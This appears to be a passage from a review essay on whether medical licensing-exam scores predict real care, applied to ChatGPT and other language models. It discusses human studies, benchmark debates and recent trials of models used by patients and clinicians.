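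With 209 doctors, a true correlation of up to about 0.18 could have produced this result, so a weak link like the ones in North America might have gone unnoticed. The ratings also left little room for differences, since at least half of the doctors got full marks for professionalism. Utomo and colleagues suggest that the examination may have brought all graduates up to a common standard, but their study can't show that because it included only doctors who had sat it.

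*Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality* (Asemu, Yigzaw and colleagues, 2024) covers 56 anaesthetists in 18 public hospitals in Ethiopia. Their licensing examination has 180 to 200 multiple-choice questions. About 62% of the 911 patients in the analysis had at least one critical incident, such as a severe change in blood pressure. The odds of an incident were 18% lower for each additional percentage point the anaesthetist had scored on the examination. Scores were not significantly related to how well the anaesthetists followed safety standards or how satisfied their patients were.

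The 18% is probably too large to be the effect of a single point. Scores in this group had a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and 0.82 to the power of 8.5 is about 0.19, so one standard deviation would cut the odds by about 80%. The American figure for deaths was 6%. Asemu and colleagues converted the scores to standard deviations before the analysis, so the 18% may be the effect of one standard deviation, which would be believable.

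Together, the studies support a modest association between doctors' examination scores and the care they later provide. The association is clearest in Canada and the United States, and multiple-choice scores account for only part of it.

### Why it might hold for people

A licensing board can rely on the link between exam scores and later performance as doctors without knowing what causes it, as long as new candidates are like earlier ones. A language model is unlike any of those candidates, so anyone who wants to apply the link to it needs to know why high scorers do better.

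One likely reason is that the score reflects a graduate's effort and training. By the time graduates sit the examination, they have spent years in medical school, including time with patients, supervised by experienced doctors. Students who worked hard and had good teachers tend to do well both in the examination and on the ward, even if the questions never tested ward skills. In Indonesia, doctors from medical schools with the top accreditation grade averaged 86 out of 100 in the observations, against 79 for the others, although examination scores did not predict the observation results.

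Supervisors also observe qualities that written exams don't test. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023), in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, studied 9,340 American doctors whose supervisors had rated them in their last year of training. Those rated below the target for professionalism and communication were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of independent practice. A multiple-choice score is a poor substitute for such ratings. In the Canadian study, its correlation with the communication score was only 0.10.

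Finally, the person who passed the exam also treats the patients. The doctor who answered the question about pneumonia listens to the patient's chest, chooses the antibiotic, explains it and comes back the next morning to see whether it worked. If something goes wrong, a regulator can investigate that doctor. In Ontario and Quebec, 71 of the 696 upheld complaints led to recommendations for counselling, further training or discipline.

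ChatGPT learned from text and has no years of supervised practice for its score to represent. Its only information about a patient is what somebody types or uploads. It also has no medical licence, and the outcome Tamblyn's team counted does not exist for a chat service, so nobody could repeat the Canadian study on it.

### Reasons to think it carries over anyway

Knowledge itself probably does explain part of the association. The Quebec doctors who knew more about drugs prescribed fewer unsafe ones, and the simplest explanation is that they knew which ones were unsafe. The same would apply to anything that gives advice about drugs. On the Japanese examination, GPT-3.5 chose blood-sugar-lowering tablets for a pregnant woman, and a model that makes this mistake in an examination will presumably make it in a chat.

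Low scores did identify the weak models. On Japan's licensing papers, GPT-3.5 failed and chose several prohibited options, while the later models passed and chose few or none. But the scores and the dangerous answers come from the same examination, so this is better evidence for generalisation than for extrapolation.

An exam score might also carry over better to some uses of ChatGPT than it does to surgery. Answering a typed question about a medicine is much closer to a written exam than performing an operation is.

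### The argument over examination benchmarks

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that researchers should stop treating medical examinations as the standard test of medical AI, because the questions are too unlike clinical work. In a Science News interview, *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly*, Raji says that when people decide to deploy a system based on tests that don't represent its use, failures that only appear in practice stay hidden, and the result is "a lot of hubris".

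Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) make a related case in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. (Raji is a co-author, so the two papers aren't independent.) They object to inferring from examination questions that a model reasons like a physician. In their account, researchers chose human examinations because they were treating the models as people. An inflated claim about sorting photographs does little harm, but a medical score suggests general clinical skill to readers. Alaa and colleagues compare the American medical licensing examination to the bar examination, which tests the baseline knowledge lawyers need.

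The Canadian results support the sceptics. Complaints rose as doctors' scores on the clinical decisions fell from 600 to 450, where 500 is the average and 100 the standard deviation, but there was no clear trend outside that range. If the same holds for knowledge generally, a higher score would not make a candidate who is already well above average any safer. ChatGPT's rise from 90% to 99% on some exam papers might then predict no improvement in care, even if ChatGPT were a doctor.

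ChatGPT also tends to get different questions wrong than doctors do. On the Spanish examinations, the questions that were hard for people only partly matched those that were hard for models, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that a model's high score is not equivalent evidence of human competence. A doctor who gets the hard questions right can usually be relied on for the easy ones, but nobody has shown that this is true of a model outside an examination.

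Kim and colleagues, who favour using the models in medical education, mention that ChatGPT sometimes included North American treatments in its answers on Peru's licensing examination. A high total score can hide this fault, and ChatGPT might advise a Peruvian patient about a drug that local doctors do not use.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about what a pass proves, but the examinations are still useful. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that OpenEvidence announced in summer 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the American licensing examination, and asks whether people would have dismissed a bad score because the examination was unrealistic or taken it as a weakness to fix. Most people would surely have worried, and rightly, because an examination that is a poor guide to who is good can still be a decent guide to who is not ready. How useful that is depends on what somebody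 wants to do with the result.

### Studying with it

A student who uses ChatGPT to go over past papers needs its exam score to be accurate and to generalise to similar questions, but doesn't need most of the other inferences from a pass to hold. No patient depends on the answers, and the student can check them against the official key. The pass mark is still the wrong standard for a tutor, because one that answers 60% of questions correctly would pass in Poland and China but get two in five wrong.

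The answer key shows only which option is right, so a model's explanations need separate checking. The small open models that took the Spanish exams sometimes gave unsound reasons for right answers, and beginners are the least able to notice.

Kim and colleagues see more promise in having the models help teachers, for example by drafting examination questions. In their workflow, the model drafts a question in stages and criticises its own draft, and then experts review and pilot the question before it goes into the question bank. They also cite a Malaysian study in which GPT-4 graded pharmacy students' short answers about as reliably as experts. Passing an examination doesn't show that a model can do these jobs, because writing four plausible wrong answers is a different skill from spotting the right one.

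### Screening a model

A hospital choosing between models could use an examination as a first filter, and drop any that fail. How much it learns depends on how often unsuitable models pass. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the model is suitable, after a pass = odds before × P(pass if suitable) / P(pass if unsuitable).

Suppose that one candidate model in five is suitable, and that a suitable one passes 99% of the time. If unsuitable models pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is suitable from 20% to about 45%. If they pass 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 21%. A fail lowers the chance to less than 1% in the first case and about 5% in the second.

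The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what has happened. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 failed exams that GPT-4 passed, so a pass was informative. Nearly all the leading models now pass the general licensing exams, so a pass on one of those is close to uninformative, though a fail would still be a good reason to go no further with a model. Specialist exams and harder formats, such as the Canadian decision problems, may stay informative for longer.

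An exam used to screen a model also has to match the intended use. The exam paper should be newer than the model's training cutoff and in the language in which people will use the model, and the hospital should test the exact version it plans to install. Japan's rule on prohibited options is worth copying, because it can fail a model that does well on average but makes a few dangerous choices.

### Advice without a doctor

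Unsupervised medical advice depends on both extrapolation and the final decision, and a pass does not support either well enough. Letting ChatGPT advise patients alone because it passed would require less of it than countries require of new graduates, who are not judged on the written paper alone. New doctors in Indonesia who have passed both the written and the practical examination still work for a year under a senior doctor before they may practise independently. Canadian graduates at the time of Tamblyn's study had to show that they could talk to and examine a patient.

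Evidence for using ChatGPT in clinical care has to come from trials with patients and clinicians. Raji suggests asking clinicians how the work is done and collecting the questions people put to a model in a pilot. Daneshjou has brought groups together to try to make the models fail, a method known as red teaming. This is a much better way to find dangerous answers than a multiple-choice exam, which can reveal only those the examiner included among the five options.

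## How the models do with patients, clinicians and open cases

Most trials of language models with patients or clinicians have appeared since the start of 2026. In Kane's terms, they test extrapolation, the step from answers on paper to the care of real people. Often people using the model do much worse than the model does alone, even when it does well.

### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama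 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Given the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those participants' odds, so probably a little under half of the control group did.

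The chatbots made no significant difference to which action participants chose. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models alone were correct 56.3% of the time, so they were much worse at judging how urgent a case was than at identifying the condition.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
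| By the model, during the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants often left out details that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Doctors know which details to ask for, and the researchers argue that a chatbot for patients will need to ask for them too.

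The participants then did little better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in the participants' final answers.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the signs of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

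Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. They also tried a cheaper test, replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

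The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or worse out of fear. The models are also old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant fails to ask for missing context less often than older models do, and less often than physicians do in written replies. That could reduce the first of the two losses. But physicians judged this by reading the replies, and a new trial with ordinary users would be needed to find out whether they now make better decisions.

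### Chatbots that patients use in China

Two Chinese trials from January 2026 tested chatbots that researchers had designed with patients and health workers. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on a small OpenAI model. It takes the patient's history before a hospital appointment and writes a report for the specialist. The patient does not have to know which details matter, which many of the British participants did not know.

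The trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. The specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the report, so they saved roughly a minute per patient overall. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up.

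Specialists rated the chatbot's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, against 1.73 for the usual reports, which were easy to improve on because they gave only the patient's age and sex. The doctors' own notes did not differ detectably between the groups, which is some reassurance that they did not copy the chatbot, but there is also no sign that their diagnoses improved. The trial measured time and ratings but did not measure patients' health.

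In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini to 2,113 residents of 11 provinces. Half of them, chosen at random, first watched short video lessons on skills such as starting and steering a conversation. Evaluators rated from the transcripts how well participants understood their health needs. Those who had taken the lessons averaged 2.95 and the others 2.34. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people, and rural residents gained less than urban ones.

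This supports the idea that some of the loss in the British study came from inexperience with chatbots. It does not show that the chatbot does better than a doctor or a web search, because every participant used the chatbot. The study had no usual-care group because doctors were in short supply and reluctant to have routine consultations recorded. Li and colleagues also report that no reply was unsafe or contained invented information, which is hard to believe of more than 20,000 turns of conversation.

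### Clinicians in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in live care, which ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients there. The team randomly gave 52 of 103 officers AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o on the electronic notes as the officer writes them and warns of possible mistakes.

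Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the tool group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The trial found no clear benefit, and although a large one is unlikely, a small one remains possible.

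The notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of their finding the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 918 at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of these cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the officer's decision to follow or ignore the advice was unjustified in 716.

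Penda Health, which runs the clinics, had already tested a nearly identical tool with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That study was not randomised, and reviewers looked for the errors in the patients' records.

A trial in Nigeria gives a reason to be wary of judging care from records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked in two clinics in the city of Kano in early 2025. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments on it and revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which one the model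 had influenced. (An error in the software spoiled the blinding at first, so the ratings cover only the last 491 patients.)

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. With the model's advice, the health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

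The model could work only with what the health worker had noticed and written down. When Abaluck and colleagues reran it on the symptoms the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health worker's plan and the physician's. The health workers followed about a third of the model's advice and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

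A reviewer who reads only the notes can't see a symptom that nobody recorded. The improvement in the Kenyan notes and the fall in errors in the 2025 study may therefore overstate the improvement in care.

### Doctors and students with written cases

Models help more when someone has already gathered and written down the facts. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 97 doctors, about 90% of them in France, worked on complex kidney cases with text and images but no answer options. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving their own first answer and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

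In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But the group gave only about 69 right first answers in total, so these probably include many where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If so, the trial provides little evidence of how often bad suggestions mislead doctors.

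Bentegeac and colleagues summarise three other trials with doctors. The table adds *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students. The trials use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
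| Everett and colleagues, two ways of working with AI | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained to use AI | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |
| Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors | 74% | 76% | 16 points above the doctors without it |
| Medical students, rheumatology | 32.4% | 77.5% | – |

Differences between the comparison groups explain some of the spread in results. In Goh's trial, all the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and GPT-4 added almost no further benefit. The French trial gave its control group no alternative resources, which makes any benefit from the model look larger. Training may matter as well, since the doctors in Qazi's trial, in a lower-middle-income country, had taken a course on using AI.

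The format of the model's advice also has an effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors read radiology cases with advice in different formats. A standard answer raised their accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, first alone and then with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The accuracy of the senior doctors rose from 58.7% to 83.3% and that of the mid-career ones from 42.2% to 68.8%. No group repeated the cases without the suggestions, so some of the gain could come from seeing the cases twice, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a rise of about 25 points.

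On written cases like these, the best models now beat most doctors, including doctors who have the model's help. But Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat the human comparison group in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

### Open-ended questions

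Tests with open answers fall between an examination and a trial. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote a marking scheme for each one, which gives points for what a good reply should contain and deducts them for faults. A language model marks the replies. OpenAI has published scores for several of the models that were tested on the national examinations.

| Model | Licensing or specialty-access examination | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard (difficult subset) |
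|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% (Spain, January 2025, text only) | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o1 | 92.6% (same paper) | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 96.3% (Japan, 2019 and 2025) | 67.2% | 46.2% |

A correct reply can miss many of the points on HealthBench's list, so a score of 32% does not mean that two thirds of the replies were wrong. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o and o1 were three points apart on the Spanish paper and ten points apart on HealthBench. GPT-4o scored zero on the difficult subset, although it had comfortably passed Japan's licensing examination.

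In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians' own questions, and a free ChatGPT service for American clinicians. The benchmark covers patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. OpenAI also had physicians answer the tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 in its basic form, while the physicians scored 43.7.

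The physicians may have scored low because they knew less, or because they wrote shorter replies that left out points a colleague would take for granted. A marking scheme penalises both. OpenAI's comparison from June 2026 partly addresses this problem, because a separate panel of physicians judged the replies directly. The panel reviewed 3,500 replies and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. OpenAI designed and ran both comparisons and sells the product, so independent repeats would be valuable. For typed answers to typed questions, though, the evidence now favours the models.

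The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* (November 2026), a column by the oncologist Ido Wolf, describes an independent *Nature Medicine* study that compared models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with two specialised medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2% and the medical tools about 89%. Physicians also rated the general models' answers higher on 100 questions that clinicians had asked in their work. The study did not compare the models with doctors' own answers.

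Models do not always rank in the same order on different kinds of test. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 public tests and split them into those with a checkable answer, such as MedQA and medical calculations, and those with open answers that other language models mark. It ranked 61 models on the first group and 12 of the stronger ones on the second.

| Model | Rank on checkable questions | Rank on open-ended tasks |
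|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Baichuan M3 (a Chinese medical model) | 8 | 3 |

Gemini's fall from first to eighth shows the risk of choosing a model by its examination score, now that the leading models are so close on MedQA. The open-ended ranking may favour OpenAI's models, because the company's GPT-5 mini was one of the markers on nearly every open-ended task and may prefer replies written in the style of its own family. Warner and colleagues usually paired it with a marker from another company to limit any such bias.

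MedHELM is an older suite that also uses several language models as markers. According to Warner and colleagues, it relies largely on private data, so outside researchers cannot repeat its results.

### Surgery: suturing and oral cases

In the September 2026 suturing pilot by Mushtaq and colleagues, two of the three models missed most of the trainees' improvement. A blinded expert scored the trainees' work on a five-point scale, and the average rose by 0.82 points over the course. The rise was 0.19 points in GPT-5.5's scores and 0.21 in Claude Opus 4.5's, but 0.77 in those of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

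GPT-5.5 gave the middle score of 3 in 68% of its ratings, compared with 39% for the expert. No model gave a 5. An examiner who gives nearly everyone a 3 will be very consistent but almost useless for detecting progress. Gemini's success is a reason to keep testing, but the pilot was very small and relied on one expert, who had helped write the scoring guide and taught on the course.

The oral-board study by Huang and colleagues from August 2026 tested how six AI systems planned in dialogue, using three cases in English: a hernia, a blocked bowel and a suspected appendicitis. Each system had to ask for examination findings and test results, describe the operation and deal with a complication. The six systems and three senior surgeons graded every performance from 0 (a dangerous answer) to 3 (a pass). GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 2.52, with 56% passes, 41% borderline grades and 4% fails. OpenEvidence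 had the highest average, 2.89, and no system received a 0.

These grades are not fully independent, because two thirds of them must have come from the AI systems, which graded themselves and one another. The results table attributes the grades to the three surgeons alone, but three surgeons grading three cases would give each system nine grades, so every percentage would be a multiple of about 11. The table's fail rate of 3.7% is one grade in 27, which fits three cases graded by all nine graders, the three surgeons and six AI systems.

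The surgeons also disagreed badly. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that approaches 1 when graders agree on who did well, was 0.70 for the AI graders and −0.92 for the surgeons. A negative value means the surgeons tended to rank the performances in opposite orders. The AI graders were more consistent, but without a reliable human standard nobody can tell whether they were right. The study had no human candidates, so it does not show how the models compare with surgeons. The models did complete three common cases without proposing anything a grader considered dangerous.

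### Few trials in the languages of the examinations

Few trials have tested the models with patients or clinicians in Japanese, Polish, Spanish, Korean, Turkish or Chinese. Chinese has the best coverage, with the two chatbot trials, but neither measured whether patients got the right diagnosis or recovered faster.

There are also open-ended tests in Chinese. *ClinConsensus* (2026) scores Chinese medical models against criteria that physicians helped to calibrate. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 56 cases of a common lung disease and a rare cartilage disease, giving them the information in stages, as a doctor would receive it. Neither paper is about ChatGPT.

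For French, the kidney trial is the closest match, although its main text does not give the language of the cases. Agweyu and colleagues mention a pilot trial in Japan in which a language model drafted notes for doctors to check. As in Kenya, the improvement was in the notes. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials, the best evidence on live care, tested health workers with much shorter training than the doctors who sit national licensing or specialist examinations. Polish or Japanese specialists could benefit less because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge.

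The results in English may not carry over unchanged to other languages. GPT-5.4 answers multiple-choice questions about equally well in all the main examination languages, but examiners write those questions carefully. Patients use dialect, leave words out and describe pain in idioms. Even with the professionally written Brazilian case reports, models named the diagnosis less reliably in Portuguese than in English. The British participants lost more than half of the models' accuracy, even though they were writing in their own language to models trained mostly on it. A trial with the same design in Warsaw or Osaka would show whether people there lose more.
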